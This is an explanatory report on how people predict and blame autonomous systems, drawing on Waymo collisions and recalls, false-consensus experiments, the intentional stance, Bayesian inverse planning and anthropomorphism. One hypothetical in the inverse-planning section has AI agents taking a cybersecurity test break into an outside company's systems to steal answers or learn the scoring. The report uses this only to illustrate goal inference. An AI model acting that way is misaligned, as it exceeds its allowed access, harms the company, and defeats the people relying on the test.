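# How people predict and blame autonomous systems

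## What it means to predict a system and to attribute its behaviour

Predicting an agent means saying in advance what it will do. Attributing its behaviour means tracing something it did back to a cause, a state of mind, or someone who should answer for the result. People constantly do both with one another, mostly without noticing, and they carry the same habits over to robots, driverless cars and software agents. Psychologists, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have each studied part of this process. The predictions matter because people act on them. A pedestrian steps off the kerb, or an overseer lets a program run overnight, based on a guess about what the machine will do next.

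### One collision and four questions

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when one of them signalled a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to stop. The taxi stopped completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's account of the same filing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating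 its software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November.

Suppose a pedestrian was waiting to cross in front of the stopped car. Before the collision, her only question is whether the car will stay where it is. Her answer is a prediction, and within seconds she finds out if it was right. Afterwards, she may ask what made the collision happen (causal attribution), what the car "thought" it was doing (attribution of a mental state), and who did wrong (blame). Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. She could know exactly why the car moved and blame nobody, or blame Waymo without supposing that the car has a mind. Here, "attribution" covers all three of these backward-looking inferences.

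Possible causes of the May collision include the blocked view, whatever the software did with the officer's earlier signal, the obstruction and the other vehicle. These are hard to rank, and an observer's ranking depends heavily on which account she has read, as a better documented crash shows. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the document with which NHTSA opened its investigation, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* brought up the SUV when it asked whether Waymo was truly at fault, since double parking is illegal in California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, later released preliminary findings, which Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarised. In that account,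 the child had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop-controlled intersection and crossed between that car and the one ahead. If this was the vehicle that the first reports called double-parked, there is much less reason to blame it, though nothing about the Waymo car's behaviour has changed.

Blame also requires a standard of conduct, which a list of causes doesn't provide. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA asked whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026). Investigators can't answer that by reconstructing speeds and distances unless someone has decided how much caution was due.

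People quickly attribute states of mind to autonomous systems. AutoSpies wrote that once the car lost sight of the officer it "apparently forgot" the order to stay put, which implies that it had first retained the order as an order. In the events the press relayed from the filing, the car only stopped at a signal, lost its line of sight and moved forward. Perhaps "forgot" is only shorthand, but there is some evidence that observers describe driverless cars much as they describe drivers. Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of cars in traffic, each with a short description of the car's behaviour. One group saw a driver at the wheel and the other saw none. Both groups rated the behaviour about equally intentional on a seven-point scale (averaging 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without), though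 the group that saw no driver rated negative behaviour somewhat more intentional (3.71 against 2.97).

The groups differed more in how much their members agreed with one another. The agreement coefficient for the intentionality ratings was 0.96 for the human-driven cars and 0.80 for the driverless ones, where 1 means perfect agreement. This difference is suggestive at most, because the confidence intervals overlap and only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had noticed that the car was driverless. Calling a car's behaviour "intentional" on a questionnaire also does not show that anyone believes the car has intentions.

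### Predictable to whom?

In this report, an autonomous system is a machine that pursues a task over time without a person choosing each action. Danks (2017) points out in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* that a system that makes its own substantive decisions and plans can act differently than people expect, which is often why people build it. An observer is anyone who must anticipate or judge the system's behaviour, such as a user, bystander, overseer, investigator or juror.

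Predictability is then how accurately a given observer, with given information, can say what a system will do. It depends on the observer as well as the machine, so the same car can be more predictable to one person than to another. In December 2025 Waymo had filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. If the pedestrian in May had read it, they would have had some reason to doubt that a stopped Waymo would stay stopped, but only some, because the filing concerned buses and not police officers. A Waymo engineer who knew how the software handled a hand signal that disappeared might have expected the car to move.

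Judgements after the event also contain predictions, and there the difference in information can be impossible to resolve. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a San Francisco father's account of a Waymo that stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a crosswalk. He and Waymo are both predicting a course of events that never took place. He says the car nearly ran her over, while Waymo says, presumably based on the vehicle's own records, that it would not have hit her.

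A formal version of the relative definition appears in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a research field. Its starting point is that some phenomena look unpredictable until a better method, or simply more effort, finds the pattern. So one first fixes a family of predictors F, limited by a budget b of data, computing power, time and so on. The unpredictability of the system is the lowest expected error that any member of the family can reach:

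Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here p̂ is the predicted probability, v is the actual outcome, and S is a rule that scores p̂ against v. Q describes the best predictor available on that budget, so a real observer may do worse, as a tired pedestrian usually would.

The paper's v measures how well things turned out, such as whether a journey ended safely, rather than what the system did. This choice matters for Danks's worry that it is hard to base trust in a surprising system on its predictability. His example is AlphaGo, the Go program that won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move no human player would have made. A spectator who could not have predicted that move could still have made a reasonable prediction about the result.

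### Scoring a prediction

A common choice for S is the Brier score. The observer states a probability that something will happen, and the outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all cases, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

Say a car stops for an officer at ten intersections. At nine it stays put until the officer waves it on, and at the tenth, where a truck hides the officer, it rolls forward. Three observers each give a probability, every time, that it will stay:

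- One says 50% every time and scores 0.25.
- One says 90% every time and scores (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09.
- One knows what a blocked view does, says 100% nine times and 0% once, and scores 0.

Even a well-informed forecaster cannot always get the score down to zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss, which has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Further study of the coin's record cannot improve on that. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from randomness in the process, as it does here, and epistemic when it comes from having observed too little. The gap between 0.09 and 0 in the intersection example is epistemic.

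### Determinism, reliability and explanation

A deterministic system always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so its unpredictability would be exactly zero if the family of predictors included every computable function. Nobody has such a family available, and the paper notes that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. A car's software could be fully deterministic and still surprise bystanders, because its behaviour depends on sensor readings they cannot see. Some randomness, on the other hand, makes little difference to prediction. If a machine randomly departs from its expected behaviour 1 time in 100, a well-informed observer would have a Brier score of about 0.01.

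Reliability is how often a system succeeds. It differs from predictability, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a set of definitions for work on autonomous systems, separates the two for the same reason. Accident totals are evidence about reliability. Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. Figures like these help someone decide whether to allow robotaxis at all, but they are nearly useless to a pedestrian trying to predict what the car in front of her will do.

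Explainability differs from predictability because explanations usually come after the fact, although the two are harder to separate because an explanation seems as though it should help people predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. The important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and a good explanation afterwards does not answer it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested the connection in an experiment with 200 people who worked with a sentiment classifier, a program that labels the feeling a text expresses. The researchers varied whether the classifier gave explanations and how random its behaviour was, then measured how predictable people felt it was and how often they predicted it correctly. Explanations changed how predictable the classifier felt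 without changing how often people predicted it correctly. When its behaviour was more random, people's predictions got worse, but they did not feel that it was any less predictable.

People who found the system more predictable tended to predict it better, but people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. These results come from one simple classifier, and a different sort of explanation might help more. They are still enough to rule out relying on an observer's own estimate of how well she can predict a machine.

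### Ninety-five right against eighty right

One system can be more reliable than another but harder to predict. Suppose two systems each attempt 100 tasks. System A gets 95 right, and its five errors are scattered, so nothing about a task shows beforehand that A will fail it. System B gets 80 right, and its 20 errors are all on one recognisable kind of task, which it fails every time.

An observer who knows both patterns takes B's 20 hard tasks back and does them herself. B then handles the remaining 80 and never surprises her. With A she meets five surprises, and she cannot take those tasks back because she cannot find them, short of checking all 100. The Brier scores for predicting success show how much of this rests on her knowledge:

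| What the observer knows | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success rate | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| The pattern of errors as well | 0.0475 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the averages will find A more reliable and more predictable than B, but someone who knows where the errors fall will find B far more predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. In one, success depends on how winding the road is, in another on how foggy it is, and in two on both together. The last two succeed and fail in no pattern that a simple model can pick up. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which one can predict that a system will work, and B's envelope has a sharp boundary.

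B is not necessarily the better system to own. The observer has to do 20 tasks herself, and she must get more than 15 of them right for her and B together to beat A's 95. People sometimes fail at tasks that a machine hands back. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance centre a query about whether the bus had active signals. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the human agent answered no, Land Line reports, and the car drove on past the bus.

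The example also assumes that somebody recognises the hard task in time. Waymo had already reported a recognisable kind of error in June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the system failed to recognise the zone. Similar incidents continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped using freeways altogether. This resembles what the observer does with B's 20 tasks, but it is much cruder, because Waymo gave up every freeway trip to avoid the few with closed lanes.

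### What people go on

If a person were driving, the pedestrian would probably predict the driver's behaviour rather well, even without error statistics. She would rely on three things, each of which assumes something that may not be true of a machine.

She would rely on similarity. If she were driving and an officer told her to stop, she would stay stopped while a truck went by, so she expects the same of the car. Using one's own reactions to predict another agent's is called projection, and it depends on the other agent responding to the same cues for roughly the same reasons. Danks gives an example of how projection can fail. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but a self-driving car might register only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing.

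She would also infer a goal from the car's behaviour. The car halted when the officer signalled, so it seems to be following the officer. Inverse planning means inferring a goal by working out which one would make the observed actions sensible. This relies on the assumption that a stable goal lies behind the actions. But a program that responds only to a signal currently in view would also have halted, and the two possibilities look alike until a truck blocks the car's view of the officer.

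To a human driver, an officer's raised hand means "stay there until I tell you otherwise". This communication works because of their common ground: each knows the rule and knows that the other knows it. The officer could not tell from the car's halt alone whether the software had registered the "until", because stopping at the line looks like an acknowledgement of the whole message.

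## Predicting others from one's own experience

A pedestrian who knows nothing about how drivers make decisions can still predict that a driver will wait at an officer's signal by asking herself what she would do in his place. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much everyday prediction works this way, and about whether this method should be considered a bias, as it often is.

### Simulation and theory

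In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that people predict one another largely by using their own minds as a model. According to this view, simulation theory, the pedestrian goes through three steps:

1. She imagines being the driver. She pretends to see what he sees and want what he wants, and leaves out anything that only she knows, such as that a van is about to pull out.
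2. She runs her own decision-making on these pretend inputs, as if she had to choose, but does not act on the result.
3. She assigns the result to the driver and expects him to wait.

People can use their own experience to predict what someone else will decide without knowing how decision-making works. They only need a decision process similar to the other person's. In the same way, an engineer can learn how a full-size wing will behave by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without solving the equations for the airflow, as long as the model is close enough to the real wing.

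The opposing view is that people apply a theory of mind, a body of mostly unspoken generalisations about how perceptions, beliefs and desires lead to actions. The pedestrian would then reason that drivers recognise police officers, want to avoid a fine, and therefore do what an officer signals. A theory can cover agents unlike the person who holds it. For example, a dog owner can predict that her dog will chase a squirrel without feeling any urge to do so herself. People can also predict such agents by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means working out what would be rational given the agent's beliefs and desires. Most people probably mix these methods, since they need some theory to work out what the driver sees and wants in the first place.

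Predicting from a theory and predicting by simulation go wrong in different ways. If a person's theory of another agent is false, she can correct it by learning the facts. If she simulates the agent, she may imagine the wrong situation, let knowledge the agent lacks affect her prediction, or use a decision process unlike the agent's. Imagining the situation more carefully doesn't fix that last error, so she could picture a machine's situation perfectly and still predict its behavior wrongly.

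### The sandwich-board experiments

If people use themselves as a model for others, their predictions should depend on what they would do. Ross, Greene and House (1977) tested this at Stanford in *The “False Consensus Effect”*. In one of their four studies, an experimenter asked 80 undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get course credit. Each student decided privately and then estimated what percentage of students would agree.

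| Sign | Actually agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 points |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 points |
| Both | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 points |

With either sign, both groups thought most students would do as they had. Overall, those who agreed happened to be nearly right.

The effect also appeared in another of the studies, in which 320 students read about hypothetical choices, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed remark of theirs in a commercial. Those who would sign the release thought that 75.6% of their peers would too, while those who would not sign thought 57.3% would. On a questionnaire about the students' own traits, habits and expectations, differences were in the predicted direction on 32 of 34 items, though they were negligible for everyday activities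 like playing tennis. Later work has mostly agreed. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found a moderate effect. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent, but buyers guessed that 69% of others had, and non-buyers guessed 29%.

People also draw on their own choices when they judge what someone else's choice reveals about that person. Ross and colleagues had the sandwich-board students rate the personalities of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused, then added up how far the ratings on eight traits departed from average. Students who had refused gave the wearer a total of 139.7 and the other refuser 106.8, so they saw wearing the sign as the more revealing choice. Students who had agreed gave the two people similar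 totals, 120.1 for the wearer and 125.3 for the refuser. People apparently look to someone's character to explain a choice they would not have made themselves. If they do the same with machines, which these studies did not test, they will attribute a mistake that no person would make to the machine itself and a familiar sort of mistake to the situation.

These results fit simulation theory but don't establish it. Zubrod and colleagues list two other possible explanations: people tend to spend time with others like themselves, and their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. There is also evidence that people picture the situation differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects on questions that leave more room for interpretation. A student who refuses to wear the sandwich board might imagine half an hour of jeering, while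 one who agrees might imagine a good joke. Each could be right about what most people would do in the situation she imagined.

### When projection is rational

At least one of two conflicting estimates must be wrong, which is part of why psychologists labelled the effect "false". The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a wrong estimate can still come from sound reasoning. The students who agreed and the students who refused had different evidence, because each student knew only their own choice. Dawes (1999) explains that how common a behaviour is in a group correlates with what any one member does. Correlation is symmetric, so any member's behaviour, including one's own, is evidence about the group.

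The size of the justified update is easy to work out. Let θ be the share of a population that would choose A, and suppose an observer has no idea what θ is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior, and her estimate that another member would choose A is 1/2. Now she finds that she would choose A herself. That is more probable if θ is high, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, which is 1 everywhere, by θ. Rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives a density of 2θ. Her new estimate is

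∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3

Someone who would choose B ends up at 1/3 by the same reasoning. Two rational people can therefore differ by 33 percentage points only because they would choose differently. The average gap in the sandwich-board study was slightly smaller, at 29 points, although the gap for "Repent" was larger.

A uniform prior assumes complete ignorance, but Stanford students presumably knew something about other Stanford students. The more an observer already knows, the less her own choice should matter. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give Dawes's general rule, which estimates the proportion choosing A as (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k people out of a sample of n chose it. If the observer knows only her own choice of A, the estimate is 2/3, as before. If she has already seen 10 people choose A and 10 choose B, adding her own choice of A only moves the estimate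 from 11/22 to 12/23, or from 50% to about 52%.

People often fail to discount their own choice in this way. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to imagine meeting one participant at random, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. Before these imagined meetings, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. Learning one other person's choice made no significant difference, although it was as much evidence as their own. After twenty, the gap was still about 15 points, when it should have been under 5. In a separate experiment with 122 students, neither warning them about the bias nor showing them the correct percentage after each estimate significantly reduced it.

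Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found a different result when they paid people for accuracy. Participants in Bonn, in groups of four, each chose whether to hold a lottery within the group. They could then win 15 euros by guessing exactly how many of the twelve people in other groups had chosen one. Participants who saw how many people in their own group had chosen the lottery gave their own choice less weight than the choices of the others. Other participants saw only their own payoff, from which they could have worked out what the rest of the group had chosen, and they did show the false consensus effect. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people neglect information that takes effort to retrieve. That can't fully explain the effect, because Krueger and Clement's students were shown the information directly. But those students only imagined the people they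 met, and may not have taken them very seriously.

People can also project too little. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Among those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Even some people who overestimated how far others agreed with them would have been more accurate if they had projected more, because they used their other information poorly. Projection can be reasonable when the target is similar to the observer and the observer has little other information.

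### When the target is a machine

The update from 1/2 to 2/3 depends on the observer belonging to the population she is predicting. Suppose the target is a driverless car, and let φ be the chance that it does A. Her own choice is evidence about θ, the share of *people* who would do A. If θ and φ are independent, her choice is not evidence about φ, and her estimate of φ should stay at 1/2.

The real case usually lies somewhere in between. Let r be the probability that the car responds to a situation as a randomly chosen person would, and suppose that otherwise its response is unrelated to what people do. Her estimate after consulting her own reaction should be

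r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2 + r/6

With r = 1 this gives the full 2/3, and with r = 0.3 it gives 0.55. Engineers build driverless cars to follow the same traffic rules as human drivers, so r may be fairly high at an ordinary red light and much lower when an officer is directing traffic and a truck drives in front of him. The observer's own reaction feels just as compelling in either case, so she needs to get r from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the car works. With that knowledge, she may be able to predict the car directly, without projection.

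Some evidence suggests that people adjust for whom they are predicting. In earlier research that Krueger and Clement summarise, people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they did not belong to. A machine is far outside the observer's group, so people might project very little onto it.

### Feeling that one understands people

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people project more onto human decision-makers than onto algorithms, and whether this gives them a false sense of understanding. In each of three experiments, about 400 online participants read about either a person or an algorithm making a decision. They rated how well they understood the process on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people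 think they know.

| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a video job interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing arthritis from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood how humans made decisions than how autonomous systems did, but most of that difference disappeared when they had to explain the process. They understood little about how either made decisions.

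Two further experiments linked this to projection. In the first, participants read that ordinary people find it either easy or very difficult to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Although this information was not about judges, it changed how much participants overestimated their understanding of a judge. After trying to explain the judge's process, participants who had read that the task was easy lowered their ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points, while those who had read that it was difficult lowered them by 0.48. The corresponding falls for an algorithm, 0.72 and 0.91, did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, asking people to write down how they differed from a radiologist reduced the fall in their ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. The same exercise made no significant difference for an algorithm.

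People may still project onto algorithms to some extent. Participants rated how well they understood their own way of judging defendants, the judge's, and the algorithm's. Their ratings for themselves correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and at 0.48 with those for the algorithm. The 0.48 could reflect weaker projection, or some people may just give high ratings to everything.

The experiments don't show that people only seem more predictable than machines, because nobody in them predicted a decision. If Gordon and Goldman are right, people can predict a decision process well without being able to explain it, since a person who simulates uses her own decision process and doesn't have to describe it. But the experiments do undermine one common reason for thinking that people are more predictable, which is that we understand how they decide. Feeling that we understand this is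 weak evidence that people are predictable. Similarly, when users of Schuff and colleagues' classifier felt that it was more predictable or less predictable, they didn't predict it any better or worse.

A fair test would have the same observers predict people and machines on the same cases, then compare the Brier scores of the two sets of predictions. Hoch's results suggest the observers would do fairly well with spouses and fellow students. There is less reason to expect this with a parole judge, whose training and experience most people don't share. Someone who knew an algorithm's exact rule could probably predict the algorithm better than the judge.

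### What shared experience supplies

Having similar needs helps people predict each other. Drivers get tired, hungry and impatient, and they don't want to be hurt. A pedestrian who sees a driver stuck behind a delivery van for five minutes can guess that he will soon try to squeeze past. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside who is running late, so the same guess could be wrong even if it had behaved just like the driver until then.

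Drivers and pedestrians also had similar upbringings. They learned as children what a uniform and a raised hand mean, along with many unwritten qualifications. A driverless car's software reflects only what its developers programmed or trained it to do. Its limits also differ from human ones, although people often expect an AI system to struggle with whatever they find difficult.

Fear of punishment makes even strangers fairly predictable. A driver who ignores a police officer could be fined or lose his licence, and a pedestrian can count on him to care about this without knowing anything else about him. Recalls and lawsuits put pressure on Waymo's managers and engineers, but not on a car at a stop line. This pressure also takes time to change how the cars behave, and after the May collision it took about six months.

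The need for similar senses is easy to overlook because it arises at the start, when the observer works out what situation the other agent is in. She can see where a driver is looking, and she knows roughly what a person can make out from there. A robot might have a rear-facing camera or a sensor that works in the dark, yet fail to recognise a temporary sign that any driver would notice. Its appearance may give few clues about what it can detect or recognise.

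In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) use "perceptual beliefs" for what a robot knows or believes about nearby objects and events because of what it has perceived. People must attribute these beliefs to a robot reliably to make sense of its behaviour, but most people who deal with robots don't understand how robots perceive things. The paper argues that this problem is significant, difficult and peculiar to robots.

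In the May collision, a pedestrian would have had to guess what the car's software had registered of the officer's signal and what it retained once traffic hid him. With a human driver, she would hardly have noticed that these were separate questions. She could also underestimate the car, assuming it cannot detect her behind a parked van when its roof sensor can. Using a theory instead of simulation would not solve this, because she would still need to know the car's beliefs to predict its actions from them.

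An experiment by Petrovych and colleagues, including Thellman and Ziemke, offers some indirect evidence. Participants saw pictures of cars with and without drivers, and rated how intentional each car's behaviour was and how plausible various kinds of cause were. They agreed well about whether a conscious goal lay behind the behaviour, with an agreement coefficient of 0.94 for cars with a driver and 0.83 for cars without. They agreed much less about whether the cause was some attribute of a person or thing near the car, with a coefficient of 0.64 for cars with a driver and −0.10, which means no agreement, for cars without. The study was small, the confidence interval for that last figure runs from −0.66 to 0.62, and nobody asked the participants what they thought the car had detected. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if people find it easier to guess a driverless car's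 goal than to guess what in its surroundings it is responding to.

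## Inferring goals from behaviour

An observer who can't predict a machine by imagining what she would do in its place may still be able to predict it by working out its goal. A person playing chess against a computer usually doesn't know how the program evaluates a position, and her own feel for the game may be a poor guide to how a much stronger player will move. But if she leaves her queen undefended, she can be fairly sure that the computer will take it, because doing so would help it win.

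### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who often used the chess computer as an example, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. People who take the physical stance reason from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, which is unworkable in practice for a chess program. People who take the design stance assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. When the design is too complicated to follow, people can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

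Dennett went further and held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Critics reply that a machine could behave sensibly by looking up every response in an enormous table and still have no beliefs. A pedestrian at the kerb can use the method without settling this dispute, because she only needs correct predictions. The method can correctly predict even a thermostat, which turns on the heating as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed that it was colder.

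The method depends on assuming that the system is rational. If a bug makes the chess computer ignore the queen, no sensible set of beliefs and desires will explain the move, and the observer should go back to the design stance or the physical one. But she has to notice the fault first, and people are good at finding reasons for odd moves, so a spectator could easily mistake a bug for a deep trap.

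### Inverse planning

Planning runs from a goal to an action, and an observer has to work in the other direction. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave this a mathematical form in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the observer thought each goal was before she saw the action. The likelihood, P(action | goal), is how probable the action would be if the agent had that goal. This is where the assumption of rationality comes in, because the model has the agent choose among its available actions with probability

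P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × U(action, goal))

Here U is the action's utility, meaning how well it serves the goal minus its costs. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake. In between, it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked objects. Partway through each animation, they asked which object the figure was heading for. The probabilities their model gave for each object closely matched people's judgements, especially when the model allowed for the figure changing its goal along the way.

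Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction in a corridor and turns left. It could be going to room A or room B, and the observer thinks these equally likely. A robot going to A would turn left with probability 0.8. One going to B would do so with probability 0.3, since the left-hand corridor also leads there but takes longer. Her estimate for A is then

P(A | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

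This depends on how rational she takes the robot to be. If she doubled β and kept the utilities the same, the probabilities of a left turn would become 0.94 and 0.16, and she would be 86% sure of A. If she thought the robot turned at random, she would learn nothing from the turn. The probabilities also depend on what the robot has detected around it, so she can't avoid the perceptual belief problem by thinking about goals.

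### Leaving out the real cause

Now suppose some robots of this type have a sensor artefact, a false reading that usually makes them veer left wherever they are going. The observer hasn't thought of this. If she had, she would have given A and B a prior of 0.4 each and the artefact 0.2, and she would have known that a robot with the artefact turns left with probability 0.9.

| Cause | Prior | P(left) | Prior × P(left) | Posterior |
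|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Going to B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Sensor artefact | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

A is still the best guess, and it is still 8/3 times as likely as B. What she got wrong is her confidence, which was 73% when it should have been 52%. One might hope that she would correct this by watching for longer, but more of the same evidence makes it worse. Say the robot turns left at several similar junctions in a row, and that the turns are independent of one another once the cause is fixed:

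| Left turns in a row | A, if she omits the artefact | A, if she includes it | Artefact, if she includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 38% | 62% |

By omitting the artefact, she has in effect given it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Her overconfidence also affects her predictions. Suppose the next junction has a different layout, so that a robot going to A would turn right with probability 0.8, and one with the artefact with probability 0.1. After ten left turns, the observer who omitted the artefact gives a right turn a probability of 0.80. She would have given it 0.37 if she had included the artefact.

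The intentional stance makes it easy to overlook a sensor artefact as the cause of a robot's behaviour, because an observer who considers only the robot's goals won't look for other causes.

Even a complete list of goals may not help if several of them lead to the same action. Suppose some AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into an outside company's systems. They may have wanted to steal the answers, as an observer might well assume, or to find out how the test was scored. If a break-in is about equally likely under either motive, an observer who knows only that it happened has to rely on what she already believed about the agents' motives.

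### When people see a mind in a machine

People don't take the intentional stance towards every machine. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, including a mind, to something that isn't human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that it has three main causes. People are more likely to anthropomorphise something if knowledge about people comes easily to mind and seems to apply, for example because a robot has a face. They are also more likely to do so if they are lonely and want company, or if they have a strong need to understand and predict what is around them, which Epley and colleagues called effectance motivation.

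If effectance motivation matters, a machine that surprises people should seem more human to them. Waytz and colleagues tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. This is only a correlation, and people who think of computers as having minds might remember more malfunctions. But in experiments, people also anthropomorphised gadgets more when the researchers described them as unpredictable rather than predictable. People anthropomorphised more, too, when they had an incentive to predict well. In a final study, people who anthropomorphised something then found it more predictable and easier to understand.

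People can find a system more predictable without predicting it any better, as the users of Schuff and colleagues' classifier showed. Erratic behaviour is also a poor reason to take the intentional stance, since it could mean that the rationality assumption is false. The reaction is still partly reasonable, because an observer should look for a more complicated picture of a machine that keeps doing things her simple one ruled out. But "it has a mind of its own" fits nearly anything the machine might do next, so to get a prediction she has to say what the machine believes and wants.

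People can explain a machine's behaviour much as they explain a person's, even when the machine doesn't look human or behave erratically. In the study by Petrovych and colleagues, removing the driver significantly changed only three of the more than fifty average ratings of what caused a car's behaviour. Attributing a mind to a machine may also affect whom people blame when it does harm, but for prediction, what matters is whether the attribution makes an observer more accurate.

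### Language models as characters

Human psychology might be a better guide to a language model than to a driverless car, because language models learn from human writing. Developers first train a model to predict how text continues (pre-training), then train it further to answer users helpfully (post-training).

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a theory of what training a language model produces. They wrote it for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the main idea to earlier writers. To predict how a story will continue, a model needs some representation of what the characters believe and want. Pre-training therefore produces something like an author who can write a huge range of characters, or personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If the theory is right, an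 observer can apply ordinary psychology to the Assistant, as she would to a character in a novel, without assuming that the network behind it has a human psychology.

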